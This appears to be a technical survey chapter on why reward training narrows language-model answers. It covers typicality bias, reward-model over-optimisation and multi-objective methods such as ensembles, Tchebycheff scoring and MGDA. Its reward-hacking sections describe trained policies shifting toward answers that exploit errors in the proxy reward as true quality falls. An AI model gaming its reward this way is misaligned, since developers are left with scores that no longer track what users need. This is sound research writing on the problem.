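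Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verbalized Sampling* that one cause of similar answers is typicality bias, a tendency of human raters to prefer familiar text. They tested for this bias in the preference data used to train reward models. Skobelev and colleagues summarise the evidence as showing that raters tend to favour answers to which a base model assigns a higher probability, even when the answers are equally correct.

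The formula for the optimum under a KL penalty shows what such a bias would do. Suppose the reward is the answer's quality, Q(y), plus a bonus for familiarity:

R(y) = Q(y) + α log π_ref(y)

Here α is the strength of the bias, and the reference model's probability serves as the measure of familiarity. Substituting this into the formula gives

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(1 + α/β) × exp(Q(y)/β)

Suppose one answer is three times as likely as an equally good alternative in the reference model. Without the bias, it would stay three times as likely after training. The bias makes it nine times as likely when α equals β, and about 177,000 times as likely when α is ten times β. The bias thus turns a mild preference in the reference model into near-certainty, and it would push models with similar pretraining towards the same answer.

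More ratings would not solve this problem, because a reward model trained on them would only learn the raters' preference for familiar wording more accurately. That preference may not be a mistake, since two equally correct answers can differ in clarity and familiar wording may be easier to read. The explanation applies only to training on human preferences, so it cannot account for the narrowing under RLVR.

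### Asking for several answers at once

Zhang and colleagues' remedy, verbalized sampling, leaves the model unchanged. The user asks for five jokes about coffee, with a probability for each, instead of asking for one joke. Zhang and colleagues report that this method produces 1.6 to 2.1 times as much diversity in creative writing as a direct request. The model generates the probabilities as text, so they may not match how often it would produce each joke.

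A later comparison suggests that most of verbalized sampling's benefit may come from asking for a list of answers, rather than from asking for their probabilities. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared the method with a prompt that simply asks for many answers, on questions with many possible answers. With up to 100 answers, verbalized sampling raised coverage slightly for an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, from 92.4% to 93.8%, but lowered it for GPT-4o, from 92.8% to 87.2%. These results are compatible with Zhang and colleagues' figure, which compares verbalized sampling with a request for a single answer.

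Both results show that a trained model can still produce answers it rarely gives to a direct request, but they don't show that reward training made those answers rare.

### Too narrow or too varied, compared with people

Skobelev and colleagues ask whether a model's variety matches that of a particular human population. They measure the collision probability, the chance that two independent answers to the same prompt are identical:

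C = Σ p(y)²

The ratio R is the model's collision probability C divided by the human one. If people choose evenly among four answers and a model chooses evenly between two, C is 1/4 for people and 1/2 for the model, so R is 2. The model is too narrow if R is above 1 and too varied if R is below 1.

The researchers tested four models with roughly two to four billion parameters on questions from the General Social Survey, the American National Election Studies and the World Values Survey. The prompt described a demographic group, and they compared the model's probabilities for the listed options with the answers of real respondents from that group. Three of the models were too narrow on all three surveys, with median ratios between 1.61 and 2.92. The fourth, Qwen3.5-2B, started closest to the human level.

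The researchers then fine-tuned each model on human answers. With more than about 3,000 examples, the median ratio was within 10% of 1 for every model on every survey. Smaller datasets sometimes made the problem worse. Early in fine-tuning, Qwen3.5-2B's ratio on the General Social Survey rose to 2.22, so supervised training can narrow a model without any reward.

A second test compared Python programs by their structure, since two complete programs are almost never identical. Before fine-tuning, the median ratios ranged from 0.74 to 1.64. Programs from the two Gemma models were less varied than the human ones, while those from the two Qwen models were more varied. Fine-tuning on human programs moved all four models' ratios towards 1. Some of the extra variety may have come from mistakes, because the human programs were all accepted solutions while the models' programs only had to be valid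 Python.

Both kinds of error follow from an identity. Let p(y) be the human probability of an answer, and let b(y) be the average error in the model's probability over many training runs on different samples. The model's expected collision probability is then

Σ p(y)² + variance between runs + Σ b(y)² + 2 Σ p(y)b(y)

The variance and the squared error always make the model look narrower. Suppose people split evenly between two answers, and half the training runs produce a 60/40 model while the other half produce a 40/60 model. The average across runs matches the human split, but each model has a collision probability of 0.52 instead of 0.50. The last term can be positive or negative. If people split 90/10 and every run produces a 70/30 model, the collision probability is 0.58 instead of 0.82, so the model's answers are more varied than people's.

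Skobelev and colleagues also prove that the two collision probabilities differ by at most the square root of KL(human ‖ model), computed with natural logarithms. Supervised training on human answers reduces this quantity, called the forward KL. At a KL of 0.01, the collision probabilities can differ by at most 0.1. However, a model can match the human collision probability without matching the distribution of human answers. For example, if people split 90/10 between two answers and the model splits 10/90, the collision probabilities are equal.

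### Which causes the evidence separates

The four models had already gone through instruction training before Skobelev and colleagues tested them, so their initial narrowness could have come from pretraining, supervised fine-tuning or reward training. Fine-tuning the models in the experiment removes this narrowness, but that does not show which earlier stage caused it.

The experiment separates problems that more data reduces from those it doesn't. Errors from learning a human distribution from too few examples shrink as examples are added. But collecting more preference data doesn't change a reward that favours familiar answers, or a target distribution that concentrates on the highest-scoring ones. Supervised fine-tuning on varied human answers can correct the model afterwards, but it does so by changing the objective.

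Kirk and colleagues' comparison is the clearest evidence here that reward training itself can reduce variety, at least in summaries. It doesn't show how much of the loss comes from each of raters' tastes, errors in the reward model, a weak KL penalty and the narrowing effect of gradient updates, because ordinary RLHF involves all of them at once. Models can also lose variety at different stages of training. Skobelev and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Karouzos, Tan and Aletras in which some model families lost the most variety during supervised fine-tuning and others during direct preference optimisation, a method that trains on preference pairs without a separate reward model.

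It is not yet known how much of the similarity between models comes from pretraining and how much from reward training. Jiang and colleagues plan to test models without instruction training but have not yet done so. If those models already compare time to a river in most of their answers, web text would explain much of the similarity. If they make the comparison much less often, later training would be responsible. Repeating that training with preference pairs whose two answers are equally familiar would then test the role of typicality bias.

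## When a higher score stops meaning a better result

A reward model that favours familiar wording makes good answers more alike. Other errors in a reward model can make answers worse, because training raises the probability of whatever scores well, even where the score is wrong. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes reward hacking as a shift of probability towards outputs that score highly on the proxy, here the reward model, but do worse on the true objective. Over-optimisation is also a kind of narrowing, because the outputs that gain probability share a feature that the proxy overrates, even if they differ in many other ways.

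### How a rare error takes over

Suppose a reference model gives a poor answer 89.9% of the time, a good answer 10% of the time and an answer that exploits an error in the reward model 0.1% of the time. The three answers have true qualities of 0, 1 and −1, respectively, but proxy rewards of 0, 1 and 2. The table shows the optimum for different weights on the KL penalty.

| Weight of KL penalty | Average proxy reward | Average true quality | Share of exploiting answers |
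|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.1% |
| 1 | 0.24 | 0.22 | 0.6% |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 3.2% |
| 0.3 | 0.97 | 0.45 | 17.5% |
| 0.2 | 1.56 | −0.19 | 58.3% |
| 0.1 | 2.00 | −0.99 | 99.5% |

As the penalty weakens, true quality first rises because good answers replace poor ones, then falls as the exploiting answer replaces the good ones. A developer who tracked only the proxy reward would see an improvement in every row. These policies are exact optima, so the fall in quality comes from the error in the proxy, not from faulty training.

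### Measuring the rise and fall

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this pattern in language models. Collecting enough human ratings would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with six billion parameters, the gold model, in place of human raters. They generated pairs of answers, labelled the one with the higher gold score as preferred, and used these labels to train smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised for the proxy's score and tracked how the gold score changed, scaling it so that the initial policy averaged 0 and the standard deviation was 1.

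They used two optimisation methods, reinforcement learning with PPO and best-of-n sampling. Selecting the best of n answers doesn't change the model, but the selected answers follow a different distribution from the model's original one, with a KL divergence of log n − (n − 1)/n.

Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the initial one. Two formulas fitted the gold score R:

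Best-of-n sampling: R(d) = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Here α and β are constants fitted separately for each method, and this β is unrelated to the weight of the KL penalty. With a larger β, the gold score starts to fall sooner.

The gold score peaks where the slope of the curve is zero. For best-of-n sampling the slope is α − 2βd, so the peak is at d = α/(2β) and its height is α²/(4β). For reinforcement learning the slope is α − β log d − β, so the peak is at d = exp(α/β − 1) and its height is β exp(α/β − 1).

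If α is 1 and β is 0.25 for best-of-n sampling (invented values), the gold score peaks at 1.00 when d = 2. This is a KL divergence of 4, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 147 answers. The gold score is 0.83 for the best of 10 and 0.66 for the best of 60,000. For reinforcement learning with α = 1 and β = 0.4 (also invented), the gold score peaks at 1.79 when the KL divergence is about 20 and falls back to zero at about 148.

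Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from results with up to 1,000 samples, then tested its predictions with up to 60,000 and found them accurate. The formula for reinforcement learning cannot hold for very small changes, because its slope is infinite at d = 0.

Both formulas describe averages over many questions, and results for single questions are much less regular. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the answer with the highest proxy score among ten was "A sponge". Among 1,000 answers, it was a sentence about a tornado, which had a higher proxy score than "A sponge" (0.90 against 0.23) but a lower gold score (−0.34 against 0.48). Among 30,000, it was an answer about a pothole, and the gold score rose again to 0.55.

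### Which errors cause a fall

Random error in the proxy does not by itself explain why the gold score falls. Suppose the proxy score is the true quality plus independent noise, both follow a bell curve, and both average zero. Gao and colleagues show that an answer with proxy score c then has an expected quality of

c × Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(noise))

If true quality and the proxy's error have equal variance, a proxy score of 2 means an expected quality of 1. Half of the apparent gain is noise, but a higher score still means a better answer on average. For expected quality to fall as the score rises, the error must be of a different kind, such as one that is much larger on unusual outputs.

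Gao and colleagues attribute the gap between score and quality mainly to outputs that are unlike the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model may keep giving longer answers higher scores well after the extra words have stopped helping.

Larger proxy models and more preference data both reduced the decline. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, however, proxies of every size predicted preferences little better than chance. Policy size mattered less. A policy with six billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, but the gold scores of both peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

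### What the KL penalty did

Most of these runs had no KL penalty. When Gao and colleagues added one, the gold score still depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point. A stronger penalty limited this movement, which had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early. At any given KL divergence, the penalty raised the proxy score but did not measurably improve the gold score.

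This result fits the theory that the KL-regularised optimum has the highest possible proxy reward for its distance from the reference model. The extra reward can come from errors in the proxy as easily as from quality. In *Over Optimization*, a chapter of his textbook, Lambert claims that a higher KL penalty reduces over-optimisation at a given KL divergence. Gao and colleagues instead observed that a higher penalty widened the gap between proxy and gold scores, although they warned that this might depend heavily on the training settings.

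KL divergence is also a poor way to compare methods. Reinforcement learning moved the policy much further than best-of-n sampling before the gold score peaked, so a KL limit that suits one method may be wrong for the other.

These experiments used GPT-3-generation models and treated the gold model as a perfect substitute for human judgement. In practice, raters' choices can differ from what people want, which adds a source of over-optimisation that the experiments leave out.

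### The same curve without a separate reward model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model directly on preference pairs. It rearranges the formula for the optimum under a KL penalty to solve for the reward, and treats the KL weight times log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) as the reward of answer y. Training raises this implied reward for the preferred answer in each pair relative to the rejected one.

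Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found that direct alignment algorithms also over-optimise. They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, each at seven KL weights. GPT-4 judged how often the model's summary was better than the one in the dataset. For all three methods, this win rate rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. With weak KL penalties, performance often peaked after a quarter of the training data. IPO over-optimised least, and the largest model trained with it showed little or no decline.

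Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted the win rates with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. But a quadratic in d, the square root of the KL divergence, fitted about as well as the formula. The results are therefore stronger evidence that win rates rise and then fall than that the formula's logarithm is correct.

Rafailov and colleagues also tested whether correcting for length would solve the problem, since DPO tends to exploit raters' preference for longer answers. They added a length correction to the training objective of the 2.8-billion-parameter model. This changed the win rate at each KL divergence, and at low divergences the corrected model did worse than the ordinary one. The decline remained, and may have become worse, because training could still exploit errors other than the length bias.

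### Preference data and divergence as separate budgets

Gao and colleagues varied the amount of preference data but found no clean formula for its effect. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, published in September 2026, propose one. They treat the number of comparisons, M, and the permitted KL divergence, K, as two separate budgets, and prove that the average gain in true reward is at most

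σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

In their model, the true rewards of possible answers are independent draws from a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and p is the chance that a given answer is relevant to a given prompt.

The limit from K holds because a policy that stays close to its starting point can make good answers only slightly more likely. The limit from M holds because M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, and the data contain no information about the rest. Even picking the best of N random draws from a bell curve with standard deviation σ gains only about σ√(2 log N) on average.

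The smaller budget therefore limits how high the true reward can rise. If K is below log(pM), the policy leaves some of the information in the data unused. If K is far above it, the policy can move further but has no more information about which answers are good. In that case, the theorem proves only that true reward cannot rise above the limit, not that it falls.

More data raises this ceiling slowly. If every answer were relevant to every prompt, increasing M 500-fold, from 600 to 300,000, would raise the ceiling by 37%, from 3.8σ to 5.2σ.

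Aouad and colleagues tested the effect of M, the number of comparisons, over this range, using a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. For each M, they recorded the highest gold score that selection with the proxy could reach. A curve in √(log M) explained 97–99% of the variation, and about 95–96% when they added noise that changed about a third of the labels. For the smallest proxy, log M without the square root fitted about equally well, so the exact form remains uncertain. They increased M by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each, so the results don't separate the effect of more comparisons from that of more varied prompts. They have not yet tested the formula with human preferences or with policies trained by reinforcement learning.

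Collecting preferences in several rounds could use data more effectively than collecting them all at the start. Gao and colleagues calculated that dividing a training run into k rounds, each with a new reward model, would add βd log k to the final gold score. They assumed that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances from each round can be summed, but tested neither assumption.

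### Goals missing from the proxy

More comparisons cannot help with a quality that the proxy leaves out. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) analyses this problem mathematically. In its model, a person values several attributes of the world, but the proxy depends on only some of them. More of any attribute is better, but each has a lower bound and all of them compete for limited resources.

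In one example, a system recommends content. Its designer values advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and utility is the sum of the four. The sum of their squares cannot exceed 100, and none can fall below 0. Suppose revenue and engagement start at 2, and diversity and well-being start at 6, so utility is 16. If the proxy counts only revenue and engagement, optimisation can first raise utility to its maximum of 20, where all four equal 5. But the proxy can still rise, so optimisation continues until revenue and engagement are both 7.1 and the other two are 0. Utility ends at 14.1, lower than at the start.

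If optimisation settles at a final state, every attribute left out of the proxy must be at its lower bound. Otherwise, the optimiser could still raise the proxy's value by slightly reducing one of those attributes and using the freed resources to increase an attribute the proxy includes.

This alone does not make the final state bad, since the gains could outweigh the losses. The main theorem gives a condition under which they cannot. It concerns the set of states that the resources allow, ignoring the lower bounds, and that have utility of at least u. This set must be compact for every number u, meaning that it includes its boundary and does not extend forever in any direction. Optimising any continuous, increasing proxy that omits some attribute then eventually pushes utility down to u or below, provided that the lower bound of an omitted attribute is low enough. Since u can be any number,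 the possible loss has no limit. The guarantee holds only if the compactness condition is met.

The proof starts from the state with the highest proxy value among all states with utility of at least u, which exists because the set is compact. Reducing an attribute that the proxy omits then frees resources to raise the proxy further. The new state has a higher proxy value than any state with utility of at least u, so its utility must be below u. Full optimisation eventually reaches proxy values at least this high.

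In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth disputes how much the theorem establishes. In one example, a person values happiness x and beauty y equally, but the proxy measures only x. Neither can be negative, and limited resources keep 2^x + 2^y to at most 20. Fully optimising the proxy brings x to about 4.25 and y to 0. If both start at 3, total value falls from 6 to about 4.25. If both start at 2, it rises from 4 to about 4.25, because beauty cannot fall below zero. If beauty could fall to −10, the total would be about −5.7. The theorem therefore guarantees harm only when the lower bounds let what the proxy leaves out fall far enough.

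Neth also objects that the compactness condition excludes every utility function with a lowest possible value, although a proxy can still do harm when there is a limit to how bad things can get.

Two of the theorem's assumptions also fit language models imperfectly. It assumes that training optimises the proxy completely, which a KL limit or early stopping prevents. It also assumes that improving one attribute eventually takes resources from another, but an answer can often become clearer and more accurate at once. The theorem is therefore more useful as evidence of what strong optimisation can do to an omitted goal than as a prediction for any particular training run.

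### Ensembles of reward models

An ensemble scores each answer with several reward models, on the idea that their scores will differ where one of them is wrong. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) compares three ways of combining the scores. Mean scoring takes the average, worst-case scoring takes the lowest, and variance-penalised scoring takes the average minus λ times the variance of the scores, where λ sets the strength of the penalty.

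The table applies these rules to three invented answers, each scored by five reward models, with λ = 0.5.

| Answer | Scores from five models | Mean | Worst case | Variance-penalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 1.00 |
| B | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 4.0 | 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.22 |
| C | 2.0, 2.0, 2.0, 2.0, 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.00 |

Mean scoring chooses B over A because one model greatly overrates B, while the other two rules choose A. But all three rules prefer C, whatever its true quality. If C is confident padding and all five models learned to reward padding, their agreement makes C's high score look reliable when it is wrong.

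Coste and colleagues tested ensembles of five reward models in a set-up like that of Gao and colleagues, with a gold model of seven billion parameters. They also ran experiments with 25% of the preference labels wrong, to imitate disagreement between human raters. With best-of-n sampling, worst-case and variance-penalised scoring showed no over-optimisation with up to 12,500 samples, but mean scoring did over-optimise when labels were noisy. Ensembles raised the final gold score by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones, compared with the average result for a single reward model.

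Over-optimisation was harder to control in reinforcement learning, where worst-case and variance-penalised scoring reduced it but did not eliminate it by themselves. Adding a small KL penalty (weight 0.01) prevented it without notably reducing performance. A single reward model needed a penalty weight of 0.2 with noisy labels, and performance fell significantly.

Worst-case scoring works only if at least one model does not overrate the answer. The five models in each ensemble had the same pretraining and preference data. They differed only in their random seeds, which set the starting values of the final layer and the order of the data. Different seeds can lead to different mistakes on unfamiliar answers, but they cannot remove a consistent bias in the data, such as raters' preference for longer or more familiar text. The wrong labels in this experiment were random, so they do not test that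 kind of bias.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues later concluded in a 2023 study that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking".

Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, train a single reward model to be similarly cautious. They repeatedly use it to select the best of several answers, then train it to score the selected answers lower relative to ordinary ones while still predicting the preference data. On Reddit summaries, this raised the win rate of best-of-n sampling against human-written summaries from 32.0% to 39.2%. A policy trained on this reward without a KL penalty moved far from its starting point and still performed well, so a large KL divergence is not harmful in itself. But the reward model must still fit the preference data, so a bias shared by the raters can remain after this training too.

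Ensembles and pessimistic reward models address errors in the proxy, but they still score each answer separately, so they don't reward variety.

### Several estimates and several goals

The members of an ensemble all estimate the same quantity, so when they disagree, at least one is wrong, and better data should bring them closer together. But scores for separate goals can differ without any error. If an answer scores 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.2 for safety, both scores may be correct, and averaging them hides the conflict between the two goals.

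An ensemble of reward models cannot account for a goal that all its models omit. If none of five reward models measures factual accuracy, their average doesn't measure it either. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem applies here because the average or minimum of several continuous, increasing proxies is also a continuous, increasing proxy, and it omits any attribute that all of them omit.

Adding the missing goal can help much more. Kim and Seo (2024), in *Rethinking the Role of Proxy Rewards in Language Model Alignment*, built proxy rewards from features that anyone can inspect and used them to train a seven-billion-parameter model. A larger reward model supplied the gold score. When they rewarded length alone, the gold score rose for the first 1,000 to 1,500 training steps and then fell steadily, while the proxy reward kept rising. Multiplying length by a measure that penalises repetition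 made the fall much smaller. Adding relevance to the question as a third factor largely removed it.

Rewarding relevance alone did not improve the gold score, so relevance could not replace the other features. Rewarding length also suits some questions better than others. The most reliable version of the reward dropped the length term for questions with a definite answer and rewarded similarity to a reference answer instead. With this version, the gold score rose steadily on both datasets.

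Kim and Seo also found that multiplying the features worked better than adding them. With multiplication, an answer with almost no relevance scores almost nothing however long it is, whereas adding the features lets enough extra length make up for any loss of relevance.

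## Training one model on several rewards: weighted sums and gradient balancing

Adding a missing goal to the reward can stop training from sacrificing that goal, as Kim and Seo found when they added relevance to a reward for length. But a model trained on several rewards does not necessarily give more varied answers. Developers usually add the rewards together, so the model is still trained on a single score. Methods that keep the rewards separate mainly control the trade-off between goals.

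### Pareto optimality

Suppose a developer scores answers for helpfulness and safety. One answer dominates another if it scores at least as high on both goals and higher on at least one. An answer is Pareto-optimal if no available answer dominates it. The same definitions apply to models, compared by their average rewards or, in supervised learning, by their losses (measures of error, where lower is better). The Pareto front is the set of score combinations that Pareto-optimal solutions reach.

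A Pareto-optimal model can still have collapsed to a single output. A model that always writes the same excellent sonnet is Pareto-optimal if no other model has a higher average score for originality or style without a lower average for the other. A model that writes fifty different sonnets with those same scores has the same averages, so neither model dominates the other. A Pareto front can contain many different trade-offs, but a developer who trains one model gets only one of them.

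### A weighted sum is still one objective

Scalarisation combines several objectives into one number, usually with a weighted sum:

R(y) = w₁r₁(y) + w₂r₂(y) + …

Here r₁, r₂ and so on are the separate rewards, and the developer chooses the weights. According to Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization*, most research on RLHF with several rewards uses this sum with an ordinary KL penalty. The optimum therefore has the same form as before:

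π*(y) = π_ref(y) × exp((w₁r₁(y) + w₂r₂(y) + …)/β) / Z

Small differences in the total reward still become large differences in probability. When goals conflict, two different answers can tie, but a small change in the weights breaks the tie. Suppose one answer scores 0.8 for helpfulness and 0.3 for safety, another scores 0.3 and 0.8, and the reference model gives them equally often. With weights of 0.5 each, both answers total 0.55 and remain equally likely. If the weights change to 0.51 for helpfulness and 0.49 for safety, the totals differ by 0.01. At β = 0.001, that difference makes the more helpful answer about 22,000 times as likely as the safer one.

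Adding a reward can make the target narrower. Suppose one answer scores 0.1 higher than another on each of two rewards. At β = 0.05, training on the first reward alone makes the better answer 7.4 times as likely as the other. Adding the second reward at full weight doubles the gap and makes the better answer 55 times as likely. If the developer instead gives each reward a weight of 0.5, the gap stays at 0.1 and the ratio at 7.4.

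### A compromise that no weights select

Suppose a model has three possible answers to a risky request. Full instructions score 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, a refusal scores 0 and 1, and a partial answer scores 0.45 on both. All three are Pareto-optimal, because switching from one to another always raises one score and lowers the other.

If helpfulness has weight w and safety has weight 1 − w, the answer with full instructions scores a total of w, the refusal scores 1 − w, and the partial answer always scores 0.45. Either w or 1 − w is at least 0.5, so no weighting makes the partial answer best.

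A KL penalty leaves some probability on the partial answer but doesn't change this ranking. The table shows the optimum at β = 0.01 when the reference model gives all three answers equally often.

| Weight on helpfulness | Full instructions | Refusal | Partial answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 49.8% | 49.8% | 0.3% |
| 0.51 | 87.9% | 11.9% | 0.2% |
| 0.55 | 99.99% | 0.005% | 0.005% |

Tchebycheff scoring can select the partial answer. It measures how far each answer falls short of an ideal point on each goal, here a score of 1 on both, and multiplies each shortfall by that goal's weight. It then chooses the answer whose largest weighted shortfall is smallest. With a weight of 0.5 on each goal, the largest weighted shortfall is 0.5 for the full instructions and for the refusal, but only 0.275 for the partial answer. The partial answer is chosen whenever the weight on helpfulness is between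 about 0.35 and 0.65.

However, Tchebycheff scoring also gives each answer a single number, so it changes which answer scores highest without preserving the others. At β = 0.1, using the negative of the largest weighted shortfall as the reward gives the partial answer 83% of the probability, whereas a weighted sum with equal weights gives it 23% and the other two answers 38% each. In this example, Tchebycheff scoring therefore favours the compromise but reduces variety.

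If only average scores matter, always giving the partial answer is not Pareto-optimal, because it scores 0.45 on both goals, while a policy that flips a coin between full instructions and refusal averages 0.5 on both. The weighted sum's failure to choose the partial answer is therefore a fault only if each answer must be acceptable by itself. That is true of dangerous requests, because refusing one user does not undo the harm of instructing another. For bedtime stories, where the two goals might be humour and suspense, users may prefer a mixture of funny stories and tense ones to stories that are mildly both.

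A developer can also apply Tchebycheff scoring to the policy's average scores rather than to each answer's scores. The coin flip is then the only optimum, because it falls short by 0.5 on each goal, while always giving one extreme answer falls short by 1 on one of them. Unlike any weighted sum, this objective requires the policy to give two kinds of answer. But if two versions of the full instructions have the same scores, replacing one with the other doesn't change the objective's value, so it preserves variety only among answers that serve different goals.

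### Which trade-offs a weighted sum can reach

If a model can represent any mixture of answers, every Pareto-optimal set of average rewards is optimal for some choice of weights, but other sets may score equally well under those weights. For example, with equal weights, the coin flip between giving full instructions and refusing scores the same as always doing either one. Weighted sums have a more serious limitation when the model cannot represent such mixtures.

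*Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning* (Hu, Xian and colleagues, 2023) analyses this limitation in networks that predict several quantities from the same input. The model has two linear layers. The first computes q features that all tasks share, and the second combines these features separately for each of k tasks. If q is at least k, all tasks can reach their lowest possible loss simultaneously, so the front is a single point and any weights can reach it. If q is less than k, the tasks compete for the shared layer's limited capacity.

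For a model with one shared feature, Hu and colleagues prove that weighted sums can reach every point on the front if reversing the signs of as many tasks as necessary leaves no two tasks' best possible predictions negatively correlated. Under further assumptions about the front's shape, weighted sums cannot reach every point if no choice of signs removes all the negative correlations. The condition allows sign reversals because the model can freely reverse a task's sign in its second layer.

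Three tasks are enough to fail this test. Suppose task 1 is positively correlated with task 2, and task 2 with task 3, but task 1 is negatively correlated with task 3. Reversing one task changes the signs of two correlations, so the number of negative correlations stays odd and never reaches zero. If the best predictions are drawn at random from a symmetric distribution, the chance of passing falls exponentially with the square of the number of tasks. A similar test applies when the model has one fewer feature than tasks. Hu and colleagues did not analyse the cases in between.

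They also checked the theory on SARCOS, a dataset for predicting the torques of a robot arm. They chose three prediction tasks that fail the test and trained 100,000 one-feature models, each with different random weights. The models clustered near the corners of the front and along parts of its edges, so they did well on one or two tasks and poorly on the rest. Two gradient-balancing methods found solutions in the middle of the front, where performance on the three tasks was more even.

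Choosing at random between whole networks, like the earlier coin flip between answers, removes this limitation too. If one trained network is used with probability t and another with probability 1 − t, the expected losses are a weighted average of the two networks' losses. Hu and colleagues show that allowing such mixtures makes the front convex, so weighted sums can reach all of it.

Other researchers have found that weighted sums work as well as specialised methods in practice. Hu and colleagues summarise two such studies. Kurin and colleagues (2022) found that a weighted sum with standard regularisation (techniques that limit overfitting) matched or beat more complex optimisers, and Xin and colleagues (2022) found that such optimisers achieved nothing that carefully tuned weights could not. Hu and colleagues do not dispute these results, but they note that Xin and colleagues' theory assumes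 a convex problem, and training modern neural networks is not convex.

One possible reconciliation is that large networks have enough capacity for tasks to compete very little, so the unreachable parts of the front hardly matter. Hu and colleagues note that any sufficiently wide network, including a non-linear one, can fit all its tasks at once. This reasoning carries over poorly to reward training, because a multi-task network produces a separate prediction for each task, whereas a language model produces one answer that is scored on every reward. However large the model is, one answer cannot both refuse a request and carry it out.

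### Balancing the gradients

The multiple gradient descent algorithm (MGDA), which Désidéri published in 2012, recalculates the weights at every step. It computes the gradient of each objective, finds the shortest weighted average of these gradients, using non-negative weights that sum to 1, and moves in that direction. *Exact Pareto Optimal Search for Multi-Task Learning* (Mahapatra and Rajan, 2021) describes this update geometrically as the point nearest to zero in the convex hull of the gradients.

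For two gradients g₁ and g₂, the weight on g₁ is

α = g₂·(g₂ − g₁) / ‖g₁ − g₂‖²

with any value below 0 replaced by 0 and any value above 1 replaced by 1. The dot multiplies matching components and adds the results, and ‖v‖ is the length of v.

Suppose a model has two parameters, the gradient for helpfulness is (5, 0), and the gradient for safety is (−2, 1). With weights of 0.5 each, the update direction is (1.5, 0.5). The dot product of this direction with each gradient gives the initial rate of change of each objective, which is 7.5 for helpfulness and −2.5 for safety. Following the weighted sum would therefore improve helpfulness but reduce safety.

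For MGDA, α is 15/50, or 0.3. The direction is 0.3 × (5, 0) + 0.7 × (−2, 1) = (0.1, 0.7), and both objectives improve at a rate of 0.5. The safety score no longer falls, but helpfulness improves much more slowly than under equal weights.

If the shortest average is zero, MGDA stops. The model is then Pareto-stationary, meaning no small change in its parameters improves every objective to first order. Every Pareto-optimal model is Pareto-stationary, but a Pareto-stationary model may be only locally good.

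MGDA can prevent one kind of narrowing. Suppose a policy gives full instructions 70% of the time and refuses 30% of the time. The gradients for helpfulness and safety are exact opposites, so their shortest weighted average is zero, and MGDA leaves the policy at 70/30. A weighted sum with weights of 0.51 on helpfulness and 0.49 on safety, and no KL penalty, would push the policy towards always giving full instructions.

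But MGDA does not preserve variety among answers that meet the same goals equally well. If every correct answer earns 1 on every reward and every wrong answer earns 0, the gradients for all the rewards are identical. MGDA then makes the ordinary policy-gradient update, which favours the correct answer the model already gives more often.

### A front that weighted sums cannot trace

Lin, Zhen and colleagues (2019), in *Pareto Multi-Task Learning*, compared weighted sums and MGDA on an artificial problem with a known front. The two losses for a point x with d coordinates are

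f₁ = 1 − exp(−Σ(xᵢ − 1/√d)²)
f₂ = 1 − exp(−Σ(xᵢ + 1/√d)²)

Each loss is zero at its own ideal point and approaches 1 far from it. Halfway between the two ideal points, both losses are 0.63. At either ideal point, one loss is 0 and the other is 0.98, so their average is only 0.49. Equal weights therefore favour an extreme solution over the balanced one, even though both are Pareto-optimal.

In 100 runs with random weights, the weighted sum found only extreme solutions. Ten MGDA runs with different starting points clustered in the middle of the Pareto front, so they produced nearly the same trade-off each time.

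Lin and colleagues' method, Pareto MTL, spreads out its solutions by assigning each run to a different part of the front. Preference vectors, which are directions in the space of losses, divide that space into sectors. Each run first moves its model into the assigned sector, then uses a version of MGDA that also accounts for the sector's boundaries. Ten runs covered the front well. Without the first step, the solutions were less spread out and missed the ends of the front.

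Pareto MTL also produced a range of trade-offs on the practical task of estimating a car camera's position and orientation from its images. One model had errors of 7.29 metres and 2.34 degrees, and another 8.41 metres and 1.77 degrees. Each trade-off requires a separately trained model, so a person who uses only one model doesn't benefit from the variety.

Lin and colleagues show that MGDA and Pareto MTL are equivalent to weighted sums whose weights change at every step. The limitation in their test therefore comes from keeping the weights fixed, not from adding gradients together.

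Mahapatra and Rajan designed EPO Search for developers who want a particular trade-off. The algorithm looks for a Pareto-optimal model whose losses satisfy r₁l₁ = r₂l₂, where r₁ and r₂ are the chosen preferences. With preferences of 2 and 1, for example, the first loss should be half the second. If the model reaches the Pareto front at the wrong trade-off, EPO Search moves the model along the front by letting some losses rise while others fall. According to Mahapatra and Rajan, Tchebycheff scoring has no theoretical guarantee of reaching the preferred trade-off from a random start when the problem is non-convex.

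### Gradient balancing in language models

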